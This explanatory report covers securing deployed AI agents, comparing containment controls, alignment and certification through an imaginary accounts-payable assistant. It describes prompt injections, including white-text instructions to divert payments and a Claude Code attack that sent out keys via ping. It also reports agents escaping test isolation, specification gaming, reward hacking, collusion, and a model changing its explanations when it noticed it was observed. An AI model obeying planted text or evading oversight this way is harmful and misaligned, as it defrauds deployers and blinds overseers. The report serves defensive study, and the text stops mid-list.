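# Securing AI in organisations: data and infrastructure controls, alignment, and certification

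## What does it mean to secure an AI system that an organisation has deployed?

Securing a deployed AI system means keeping it from exposing an organisation's data or taking actions that nobody in authority approved. The systems discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Organisations first used these models mainly to answer questions and draft documents. Many now connect them to email, databases and payment software so that they can also read records and act on them. A model connected to such tools is called an agent.

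People disagree about how to secure a deployed AI system. Some want hard limits on what an agent can access, whatever the model does. Others rely on training the model to behave well, or on testing and certification by an outside body.

The disagreement already matters to many large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The answers are self-reported and "scaling" is vague, so the survey is better evidence of a trend among large firms than of how many agents can access anything sensitive.

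### The model and the system around it

A model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money. The system an organisation deploys includes more than the model. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a fuller list of the components around the model: written instructions that set its role, a memory, tools and the protocols for communicating with them, controls such as access restrictions and human approvals, and logs of what happened.

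The system also includes the agent's credentials, which are the secret keys or tokens that prove its identity to a database or mail server. Anyone who steals them can act as the agent. The people who configure the agent, give it work and approve what it proposes, sometimes without checking it, are part of the system too.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break an agent's work into a loop:

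1. The agent receives standing instructions from whoever built it and a request from a user.
2. It may fetch relevant documents from a database.
3. It may reason about a plan.
4. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it.
5. Other software executes the call.
6. The result goes back into the text in front of the model, and the loop returns to step 2.

The model never acts directly. It writes a request at step 4 and something else carries the request out at step 5, so a check can go between the two steps.

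A chatbot has no such loop, or only a limited one. It produces an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent may have sent a mistaken payment or email before anyone checks. In practice the line between chatbots and agents is blurry, and IMDA suggests assessing any agent's action-space and autonomy separately. Its action-space is the set of systems it can reach, and whether it can only read them or also change them. Its autonomy ranges from needing a person's approval for every step to having its actions reviewed only afterwards. An agent with great freedom to plan but read-only access to a test database can do fairly little harm.

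Responsibility for securing a deployed AI system is split between at least two organisations. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", trains and supplies the model. The deployer uses the model with its own data and systems, often through software sold by a third firm. Usually the deployer plays no part in training the model, and the developer doesn't decide which mailboxes and databases the deployer connects to it.

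### An accounts-payable assistant

Consider an imaginary manufacturer that pays several hundred suppliers. It licenses a model from a developer and builds an assistant for its finance department. The assistant reads supplier emails, looks up the supplier's record and prepares the payment. It has access to four systems:

| System and data | What the assistant can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
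| Invoices mailbox, which accepts mail from anyone | Read every message and attachment; send, reply and forward to any address, with attachments | Open other mailboxes |
| Supplier records: contacts, payment terms, bank details | Read and edit every field of every existing record | Create or delete a supplier |
| Contracts folder: signed supply contracts, with negotiated prices | Read any contract and attach it to an email | Edit a contract |
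| Payment system | Prepare a payment to the bank account on the supplier's record | Release a payment |

The assistant has no web browser and cannot run code. It logs in to all four systems through one service account, an identity for software rather than a person. The systems therefore check what that account may do, but not who wrote the email that prompted the work. Nobody watches the assistant process the mail. The only human step comes at the end of the day, when a finance clerk releases the prepared payments from a screen that lists supplier, invoice number and amount.

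These permissions are broad but plausible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation grants that access to reduce friction and reviews it only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and can do everything the agent can, including approve payments, while the logs show what looks like normal activity by a trusted account.

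### Three sources of harm

An outsider may manipulate the model by writing something it will read, and so get the agent to misuse its permissions. Manipulation can also start much earlier, through corrupted training data or planted backdoors, both of which NIST counts among the threats to agents.

An AI system can also cause harm without an attacker, because the model makes a mistake or pursues something nobody asked for. An assistant might misread a blurry invoice and record the wrong account number, or pick the right tool and pass it the wrong value. In specification gaming, a system meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. Agents may also break out of the limits meant to contain them. *Agent Security is a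 Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several American universities, among others, cites a case from internal evaluations at OpenAI. Agents running with reduced safeguards in the model bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The deployer's own people are the remaining source of risk. Administrators grant too much access, as with a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Some systems check permissions only at start-up, so access can continue after the reason for it has ended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes users approving permission requests without understanding them. Employees also bypass the rules. An opinion article in Observer describes staff pasting source code and customer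 data into AI tools that keep no audit trail, but it gives no figures on how common this is.

Real incidents combine these sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. Text hidden in a code file instructed the agent to collect secret keys from the user's machine and send them out through "ping", an ordinary command for testing network connections. The attack also relied on a mistake by Claude Code's makers. They required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping.

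### Prompt injection

The Claude Code attack was a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the instruction somewhere the model will come across it, such as a web page or an email. Wang and colleagues also distinguish a supply-chain form, where the instruction is in the training data or in the reference database the agent consults. The indirect form is the main worry for the accounts-payable assistant because anyone can send email to its mailbox.

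SQL injection, a problem in older software, looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Programmers have a thorough remedy, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent remedy.

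A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The builder's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email are all part of that sequence. Builders put markers between them, and developers train models to give the builder's instructions priority. But any effect the markers have comes from training, and nothing in the model's architecture prevents a sentence in the email from influencing the output as a sentence from the builder would.

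David C therefore prefers a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but on this view a language model is inherently confusable, so a deployer can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it causes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Both claims are expert judgements about current models, not proofs.

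The assistant would be useless if it ignored every instruction that arrives by email, because supplier emails are full of legitimate requests: pay this by Friday, send the remittance advice to our new address, note that we have changed banks. Wang and colleagues call jobs like these context-dependent tasks, meaning that the agent has to decide what to do based on what it finds along the way. They found that many defences look effective in tests largely because the tests leave such tasks out.

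Suppose an email arrives from an address one letter away from that of a real supplier, with a plausible invoice attached. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, a paragraph tells the assistant to replace the supplier's bank details with an account number given below and to forward the supplier's current contract to an outside address. The service account has permission to do both. If the model follows these instructions, the contract leaves the company at once, and the next payment the assistant prepares for that supplier will go to the attacker's account when the clerk releases it. The attacker has not stolen a password or exploited a bug in any of the four systems.

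### Three approaches

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that commenters who answered NIST's consultation widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and that established cyber security practice still applies but needs adapting. The three approaches differ on how to adapt it and how much weight to give other measures.

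**Data and infrastructure controls** are limits, enforced outside the model, on what it can read, which tools it can call and where it can send information. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. These controls may include a reference monitor, which checks each requested action against a security policy before it happens, and information-flow control, which labels data and blocks forbidden flows. The deployer does most of this work, sometimes together with the firm that built the application. Human approval also counts as a control if software enforces it. An instruction to the assistant such as "never change bank details without asking" does not count, because it works only if the model follows it. However, NIST lists prompt engineering among its system-level controls, so usage varies.

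**Alignment** acts on the model itself, through training and testing meant to make it pursue what its users and developer intend and refuse what they forbid. This includes resisting prompt injection and avoiding specification gaming, which involves no attacker. The developer does this work, mostly before the deployer receives the model. The deployer can choose between models, write clear instructions and run its own tests, but it generally cannot change the training. Alignment is attractive because good behaviour could extend to situations that no administrator thought to write a rule for. In the example, the hope is that the model reports the white paragraph as suspicious and carries on with the invoice.

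**Certification** deals with evidence about the other two. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) page *Conformity assessment* describes it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The certifying body is separate from both the developer and the deployer. A certificate does not itself change the model or its permissions, although a company may well change both to get one.

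People often use the word "certified" for things that are not certification. A standard, such as TS 104 223 from the European standards body ETSI, only states requirements, in this case baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. A company can follow a standard without anybody checking. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Government guidance such as IMDA's framework is advice, and following it does not earn a certificate either. A voluntary commitment is a promise about future conduct.

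A company can attest that it has met stated requirements. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) calls this *first-party attestation* in its vocabulary and says it should not be called "self-certification", to avoid confusion with the work of certification bodies. Another IEC entry cautions that a statement of conformity, whoever issues it, carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

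What the certificate covers also matters. The manufacturer in the example could ask for a certificate covering the developer's model, the finished assistant with its four connections, or the manufacturer's own procedures for managing AI. Only a certificate for the assistant would necessarily concern the permissions that the attacker's email exploits.

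## Who argues for which approach, and on what grounds?

Cloud companies and security specialists make most of the public case for controls outside the model, while much of the case for alignment comes from AI developers. Binding rules have a more varied group of supporters, including some developers as well as critics who don't want developers to police themselves. The disagreement is mostly about which safeguard an organisation should rely on most, and hardly anyone defends one approach and rejects the rest.

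### Nadella's case for containment

On 10 October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted an essay on X called "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, as The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* explains.) Nadella argues for containment, which means limiting the harm a model can do on the assumption that it may misbehave. Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* and NDTV Profit (2026) quote the essay at length. Its argument has four premises:

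1. Engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to a specific piece of code. Nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or to particular weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.
2. Organisations nevertheless give models access to their most sensitive data and let them take critical actions.
3. Any capable actor with that much access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, whether or not it is malicious.
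4. A company remains responsible for what AI does on its behalf, whatever assurances the developer gives.

Nadella concludes that a company should treat a model as compromised from the start and keep control of what it can access and do. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". In the accounts-payable example, the developer would supply the model that reads the invoices, while the manufacturer would decide, through software the model cannot alter, whether the assistant may change a bank account number.

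In security, "insider risk" means the danger from people with legitimate access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applied the term to AI a year and a half before Nadella did, drawing on the methods employers use to vet and supervise staff. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had already recommended "Agentic Zero Trust". Under zero trust, no user or system gets access merely because somebody considers it trustworthy.

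Unlike employees, AI systems don't hold grievances against their managers, as *I'm Sorry Dave* points out, so some of the warning signs that employers look for in people have no obvious counterpart in AI. The practical measures used with employees transfer better to AI systems. Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite* lists them as establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and keeping systems separate.

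The argument for containment depends mainly on the claim that any capable actor can make mistakes or be manipulated. Even if engineers could explain every output of a model, it might still follow hidden instructions in a supplier's email, so better explanations of model behaviour would not remove the need for containment. The claim about responsibility is a different kind of premise, and some people object that it shifts the burden to buyers. Even a company that assumes the worst about its model is better off with one that rarely misbehaves, so the argument does not show that training is unimportant. In Clubic's interpretation, Nadella leaves the question of alignment aside.

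His seven principles go well beyond access limits. The right-hand column applies each of them to the accounts-payable assistant.

| Principle | What Nadella asks for | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No model is the only basis for an important outcome or the only check on its own work | A separate program or model checks every change of bank details |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves tamper-resistant evidence that people can read | A log outside the assistant's reach records which email led to which change |
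| Verifiability | The company keeps testing the whole system, including failures, attacks and updates | Staff send hostile test invoices after every update |
| Independent controls | The company sets the permissions, and the model cannot extend them | The IT department controls the service account |
| Independent auditability | The model does not control the evidence used to assess it | Auditors work from mail-server and bank records rather than the assistant's summaries |
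| Containment | An authorised person can pause or shut down the model in the middle of a task | A clerk can stop the assistant halfway through the mailbox |
| Incident disclosure | The company promptly tells those affected what failed | The manufacturer tells the supplier that its contract has leaked |

Only independent controls and containment directly restrict what the assistant can do. Most of the other principles produce evidence about how the system behaves, and independent auditing overlaps with certification. The essay is also a statement of Nadella's own view. The Vanguard USA notes that the essay sets no timeline or standard and leaves open who would write or enforce the common containment standards he calls for.

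Nadella is wary of using models to supervise models. He uses the term "nested black boxes" for a setup in which one model does a job and another checks it, all inside software that nobody can inspect. He also insists on access to a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but he doesn't think this is enough, because developers cannot yet ensure that a model's account of itself is faithful. He therefore relies on a principle from the 1970s, also applied by reference monitors, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms governing its permissions.

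Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, backed the essay. So did Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, who spoke of a "zero trust" era for business AI. Suleyman works for Nadella, and Business Standard cautions that these reactions do not amount to an industry consensus.

### Gallot's post and Project Perception

Nine days after the essay, Microsoft announced products based on it. Hayete Gallot, who heads the company's security business, made a blunter claim in an accompanying post: "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". Frontier models are the most capable ones available.

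Gallot concludes that agents are "agentic insiders" and need continuous supervision, and Business Today quotes her reasons. She says developers train models to attain results, which often leads to reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. These developers do not train the models around the norms and judgement of a particular organisation. Agents may also adapt in unexpected ways or collude with other agents, even when no attacker is involved, and companies have given many agents more permissions than they need.

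Her argument depends more than Nadella's on the current state of training. If developers learned to prevent reward hacking, one of her main reasons would weaken, but his point about error and compromise would still hold. Her conclusion also goes further than her evidence. If training "often" produces a fault, there is good reason not to rely on a model's behaviour alone, but it doesn't follow that all models are equally untrustworthy.

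The products extend Project Perception, a security system made up of AI agents that Microsoft announced in July 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, its red agents probe for weaknesses, blue agents investigate threats and green agents make fixes. The October release adds Guardian Agents, which supervise the other agents a company runs.

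Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) describes a design in which each agent has its own identity and receives permissions for an approved task, which expire when the task ends. The system continually estimates the agent's risk from signals such as which data it can reach and whether it seems to be drifting from its assignment. As the risk rises, the system can restrict the agent to reading, cut its network connections, require human approval or stop it. For instance, if an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated, it could lose permission to approve expenses but still be allowed to review them.

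Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that "trusted" AI agents carry serious security* objects that Microsoft's answer to rogue AI is more AI, which is close to Nadella's own worry about nested black boxes. Microsoft replies that it surrounds unpredictable models with deterministic controls, which give the same answer every time in the same circumstances. Nadim Abdo, the Microsoft vice-president responsible for identity and network access, also wrote that no model should be "its own security authority".

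The reply works better for some parts of the system than for others. Company-wide policies set fixed limits, and an agent cannot obtain authority that its user lacks. Those limits would still hold if a Guardian Agent wrongly judged the fraudulent supplier email harmless. But the additional restrictions depend on the Guardian Agent's judgement, so they would never take effect. If the fixed limits allowed the assistant to forward contracts, nothing would stop it from forwarding this one.

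### Garman's case for engineered limits

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), published a post in November 2026 that also puts the controls outside the model but gives a smaller role to stopping it. He argues that models are optimisers, which push towards whatever objective they receive. He compares them to water, which will find a crack in the foundation without wanting to get into the basement. According to TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026), models also change so often that good behaviour today is a poor guide to behaviour in a few months. Garman concludes that engineers should build systems in which "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them".

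Garman and Nadella differ most clearly over the emergency brake. Nadella uses it as his image of containment, meaning that somebody must always be able to halt a model in the middle of a task. Garman answers that drivers rely mainly on ordinary brakes, steering and suspension to keep the car safe, with the emergency brake as a last resort. Hindustan Times presents this as a rejection of the "kill switch", though Garman keeps the brake and Nadella also asks for many other measures.

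Nadella and Garman also differ in emphasis. Nadella wants audits, incident disclosure and common standards, which all require cooperation beyond a single company's engineers. Garman thinks hype about AI risk is making organisations worse at managing it, and says they can already make better security choices through solid engineering. He wants this work to accompany the policy debate rather than replace it. He also asks developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously.

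The fraudulent invoice supports Garman's argument about the brake. A stop button would come too late to save the contract, and it could save the money only if someone noticed the changed account number before the clerk released the payment.

Garman also proposes that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. The upper limit alone might not help the manufacturer, because a finance clerk may well have permission to edit bank details and email contracts. An assistant with the same permissions could do everything the attacker wants. The useful part of the advice is "often far fewer", but somebody still has to work out which permissions to remove.

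### The case for starting with alignment

Developers who put alignment first treat the model's behaviour as the first defence and monitoring as a further layer. They appear to reason that the model's judgement decides what happens where no administrator has written a rule, that training can measurably improve that judgement, and that monitoring can then catch some of the remaining misbehaviour, partly by reading the chain of thought.

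OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, offer some support for the second step. In an internal safety test of models operating a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 3.4% with Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the test did not measure error rates in ordinary office work.

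The same tests also cast doubt on the third step. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In tests of its ability to evade oversight, the model began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations. OpenAI adds that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. Even so, the two layers may not be independent, because a more capable model may behave better on average but also be harder to check when it misbehaves.

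Developers do not generally claim that alignment is enough. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes agent security in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share. The brief also acknowledges trade-offs with usability and friction for users. Nadella could accept most of that, but he and the developers disagree about what a company should assume about the model when setting permissions.

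### Who can refuse permission?

Dave Vellante, an analyst at theCUBE Research, also starts with alignment but doesn't want developers to decide whether they have achieved it. In *The AI control gap* (2026), which draws on conversations with Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, he describes a gap between what AI can do and what the evidence shows it can be trusted to do. A successful demonstration doesn't prove that a system will stay within its limits once deployed. Someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and companies that assess themselves or one another have a reason to be lenient. Vellante therefore wants independent overseers who can enforce their decisions. He thinks the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 falls short because it creates no public authority with guaranteed access or the power to impose penalties.

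Calkins also argues that industries able to cause great damage should have to prevent it in advance. Governments require banks to hold sufficient funds and power plants to have adequate safety procedures, rather than waiting for lawsuits after a disaster. The analogy makes a good case for acting early, but it is less helpful in deciding what an inspector would check, because a bank's capital is much easier to measure than a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions. An authority with power over models would also leave many decisions to individual organisations. For example, it could block the release of an unsafe model without considering whether one manufacturer's assistant should be able to forward contracts.

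OpenAI asks for mandatory national requirements, arguing that governments must act to contain the risks of AI. Critics of self-policing such as Kashyap Kompella, founder of the research firm RPA2AI, argue that voluntary restraint won't work because competition pushes developers to keep going even when some of their own researchers consider the risks very serious.

Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, advises companies to add protections around their own use of AI while regulators catch up. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), she recommends that they concentrate on what they control, such as data and cyber security governance. They can also copy requirements that American states are starting to adopt, for instance by demanding an independent assessment before they buy from a supplier. She also suggests asking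 whether every task needs a frontier model.

This advice doesn't depend on who is right about alignment. The manufacturer can act this week to remove the assistant's permission to forward attachments, but it cannot retrain the model or pass a law. It might also find that an ordinary program can match invoice numbers to orders, leaving less for the model to do. But Kornutick's argument is about what a deployer can change soonest, and those changes may not be enough.

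### Commercial interests

Almost everyone in this debate has something to sell, and Microsoft's position is particularly complicated. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) relays a TechCrunch writer's criticism that Microsoft's approach is self-serving because the company invests in OpenAI and Anthropic and builds its own models, but wants customers to buy their security tools from Microsoft rather than from the models' developers. Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026) presents the new controls as features of Project Perception and of Microsoft 365 E7, a commercial software package. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* reports Nadella's warning that a few AI systems could capture all the economic returns. Given that concern, Microsoft benefits if customers treat models as interchangeable and trust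 the system around them.

AWS is in a similar position. Shortly after Garman's post, it launched products for giving agents verifiable identities and governing what they do, which ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes. Developers gain when customers trust their models with more valuable work. They also face cheaper competition from open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which anyone can download and run. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of developers' calls for a slower pace suspicious, but believes they have real safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety". Vellante's main interviewee runs a business software company, and Gartner sells advice to the kind of company Kornutick is advising.

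Public rules can also serve commercial interests. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, thinks many of the developers' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but he fears that governments will let the largest companies form a "safety cartel" and decide what counts as an acceptable risk and who may compete. He objects to developers controlling the rules and favours public obligations such as those in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

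These interests do not show that any of the arguments is wrong, but they affect how far to take someone's word for a claim that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's 3.4% figure and Microsoft's account of what Guardian Agents can do therefore need independent testing. An administrator can look up whether the manufacturer's service account can forward contracts, so nobody has to take that claim on trust.

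Neely (2026), in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, thinks Microsoft's warning deserves some weight because companies rarely disparage products on which they have staked billions. This argument has some merit, but the warning may harm Microsoft's business less than it appears to, since customers who distrust models have more reason to buy Microsoft's controls.

Support from people who don't sell the controls is better evidence. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view of prompt injection almost a year before Nadella's essay. The internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla wrote in *AI security policy* (2026) that nobody knows how to secure agentic systems completely. Both support the premise that a model may fail despite its training, but neither shows that a particular vendor's product will contain the damage.

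Interests can also influence which cause of an incident people emphasise. In *The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs*, the security vendor Obsidian Security discusses agents that escaped test environments at two developers and compromised outside organisations. It attributes the incidents to misconfigured access and says they involved no alignment failure. Yet by its own account, the agents kept pursuing their tasks after gaining access they shouldn't have had. Someone who puts alignment first could reasonably call that a model failure, while accepting that the access was also a mistake.

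## How do controls on data and infrastructure limit an AI agent?

Controls on data and infrastructure put ordinary software between the model and everything it can affect. Nadella and Garman want companies to work this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the technical argument for this approach and sets out the principles the software must follow.

### Treating the model as untrusted

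An operating system treats the programs it runs as untrusted and checks their permissions before letting them open a file. The paper proposes that organisations treat the model inside an agent the same way, with controls that hold whether the model is well trained, under an attacker's influence or pursuing goals of its own.

Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist deliberately altered pictures, but attackers repeatedly got past their defences. Attackers have since done the same to language models without much more effort. The argument is that agents offer a better place to intervene. An image classifier just gives an answer, whereas an agent needs other software to carry out each action, and that software can block it.

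Past models were easy to fool, which suggests but doesn't prove that future ones will be too. Explicit rules would have advantages even if models improved a lot. An administrator can explain a refusal by pointing to the rule behind it, and can check the rules against a specification instead of only trying out known attacks. Removing a permission also never re-enables something the rules already blocked, as long as the enforcement software works and nothing else changes. Retraining a model offers no such assurance. Even so, the paper presents these controls as an addition to training.

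### Five principles

The paper's principles concern the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the security rules to hold. For an agent, this excludes the model but includes the operating system, the software that isolates the agent, the security policy and the reference monitor that applies the policy to each request.

Least privilege limits what an AI agent can reach. Android phones apply it by stopping one app from reading another app's files.

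Tamper resistance protects the trusted computing base from the agent and anyone manipulating it. The paper treats the model itself as a possible attacker, so the monitor has to handle any request, however strange. Small, single-purpose components are easier to protect than large, general ones.

Complete mediation means every request passes through the monitor. One unchecked route can defeat all the other controls. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, agents reached the internet through a package-download service that could make connections on their behalf.

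Secure information flow concerns what happens to information once the agent has it. The accounts-payable assistant may need to read a contract to check a price, but it has no reason to email that contract to a stranger. Read permission only grants or denies access to the contract, so controlling where the information goes next requires a separate rule.

Finally, the design has to allow for human error, which includes bugs in the monitor as well as careless approvals and loose permissions.

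All five principles depend on somebody writing the right policy. This is difficult to do for a general-purpose agent, because its permissions should change with each task and the task may be given as a vague sentence. A reference monitor cannot enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" until somebody defines "sensitive". Researchers have used language models to translate such sentences into formal rules, but according to the paper, nobody can yet guarantee that the translation is correct. The accounts-payable assistant is an easier case because it does the same few jobs every day, so an administrator can write its rules by hand.

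### Why a second language model makes a weak monitor

The paper argues against getting around the policy problem with a second language model that reads each request and judges whether it looks safe. It objects that such a monitor has no exact statement of what it will allow and refuse, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy consistently. Cryptography also relies on probability, but its chance of failure has a known limit, based on mathematical problems that are hard to solve.

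The second model, which guards the agent, also reads text that an attacker can influence, so an attacker can combine text that fools the agent with text that fools the second model.

The official advice is more favourable to this idea. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommends using a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls for fixed controls outside the agent, but says specialised agents might eventually replace some of them.

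As with Microsoft's Guardian Agents, the fixed rules still apply if an attacker fools the second model. This protection weakens if an administrator loosens the rules because the second model monitors the agent, or lets that model grant permissions the rules would deny.

### One email and six layers of control

Suppose the accounts-payable assistant receives the fraudulent supplier email and, following the hidden paragraph, tries to change the supplier's bank details and forward the contract to an outside address. Several layers of control can hinder these actions.

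Much of the practical advice on these layers comes from the joint guidance and from a 2026 guide by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a cyber security training organisation. They wrote it with three AWS security specialists for companies that run or are building agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports the guide's main recommendations, including the statement that "the model is never the control".

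**Identity and credentials.** The joint guidance recommends that each agent have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys, and that systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. It also recommends that credentials expire when the job is complete. AWS's *Agentic security*, which summarises the SANS chapter, likewise recommends temporary credentials with a narrow scope. AWS's cloud service lets a programmer give one agent separate credentials for each tool.

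The assistant's permanent service account, which opens all four systems, goes against this advice. The manufacturer could replace it with a credential that lasts for one invoice and covers only one supplier's record and contract. A stolen copy would soon stop working, and the attacker could not reach any other supplier's contract. But the assistant holds the credential legitimately, so it could still misuse whatever access the current job requires.

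Rittenhouse and Johnson, like Garman, would limit an agent to its user's permissions. They recommend applying that limit when the agent searches for data, and filtering the results before they reach the model.

This advice fits an agent that answers an employee's questions better than it fits the assistant, which starts work whenever an email arrives. The manufacturer could instead release a supplier's record only when the sender's address exactly matches the one on file. That would stop this email, whose address is one letter off. It would not help if the attacker had broken into the supplier's real mailbox, and it would inconvenience suppliers who send invoices from several addresses.

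**Checks on each tool call.** Under a default-deny policy, the monitor refuses any tool call that no rule expressly allows. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this the most critical pattern in agent security, and suggest writing the rules in Cedar or Open Policy Agent, two existing tools for authorisation policies. According to Help Net Security, the pattern is critical because the check works even while the model is misbehaving or acting on a poisoned prompt.

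The monitor has to check the details of a call as well as the name of the tool. The assistant uses the same "edit record" tool to correct a phone number and to replace a bank account number, so a rule based only on the tool's name must allow both or refuse both. AWS describes a gateway that inspects individual parameters, which would let the manufacturer allow the phone number change and refuse the bank account change.

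**Outgoing traffic.** An agent can leak data without sending an email, for example by requesting a web address that contains the stolen text or displaying an image whose address contains it. Controls on outgoing traffic therefore restrict which outside destinations the whole system can contact, whichever tool makes the connection. The assistant has no browser and cannot run code, so email is the main way it could leak data. The mail server could block its messages to any address that isn't in the supplier records.

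The attacker could get around that rule by telling the assistant to add a new contact address and then send the contract there, because the assistant can edit every field in those records. Once the mail server relies on the contact list, the list becomes part of the trusted computing base, so the assistant must no longer be able to change it on its own.

**Logs.** The joint guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that deleting logs require a person's approval. Rittenhouse and Johnson want every prompt, tool call and response stored where nobody can alter it. Logs won't stop the assistant from sending out the contract, but investigators can use them to find which email caused it to do so. Logs also provide the evidence for automatic responses, such as revoking the agent's credentials or cutting off its outgoing connections.

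Detecting an attack from logs takes preparation. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of normal behaviour before tuning detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running during that month, before the rules are tuned. The joint guidance adds that an agent's long chains of reasoning can fill logs with so much repetitive material that important entries are hard to find.

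**Human approval.** Under the joint guidance, the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Approval is for actions that would be costly or hard to reverse. AWS warns that if people have to approve everything, they start to approve by reflex, and the organisation shifts the blame to reviewers it has "placed in a position to fail".

The finance clerk is already in that position, because the release screen leaves out the account number. A better checkpoint would come when somebody proposes a change of bank details, and would show the old and new account numbers and the email requesting the change. The clerk should then phone the supplier on a number the company already holds, because any phone number in the email may have come from the attacker.

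The agencies would probably object to using the assistant at all. Their guidance recommends that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and handling payment data and confidential contracts is hard to describe as either. They also suggest considering other ways to do repetitive work, including eliminating low-value processes.

### The rule against combining three capabilities

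Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He reasoned that untrusted content can carry an attacker's instructions, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and outside communication lets the agent deliver it. An administrator can spot this combination without studying individual tool calls, and removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

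Willison's warning was mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers. A supplier can fix a leak in its own product, but it cannot control what happens when a customer combines that product with others. He distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, because the attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Meta credits Willison and a similarly named policy from Chromium, the open-source browser project. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

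- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
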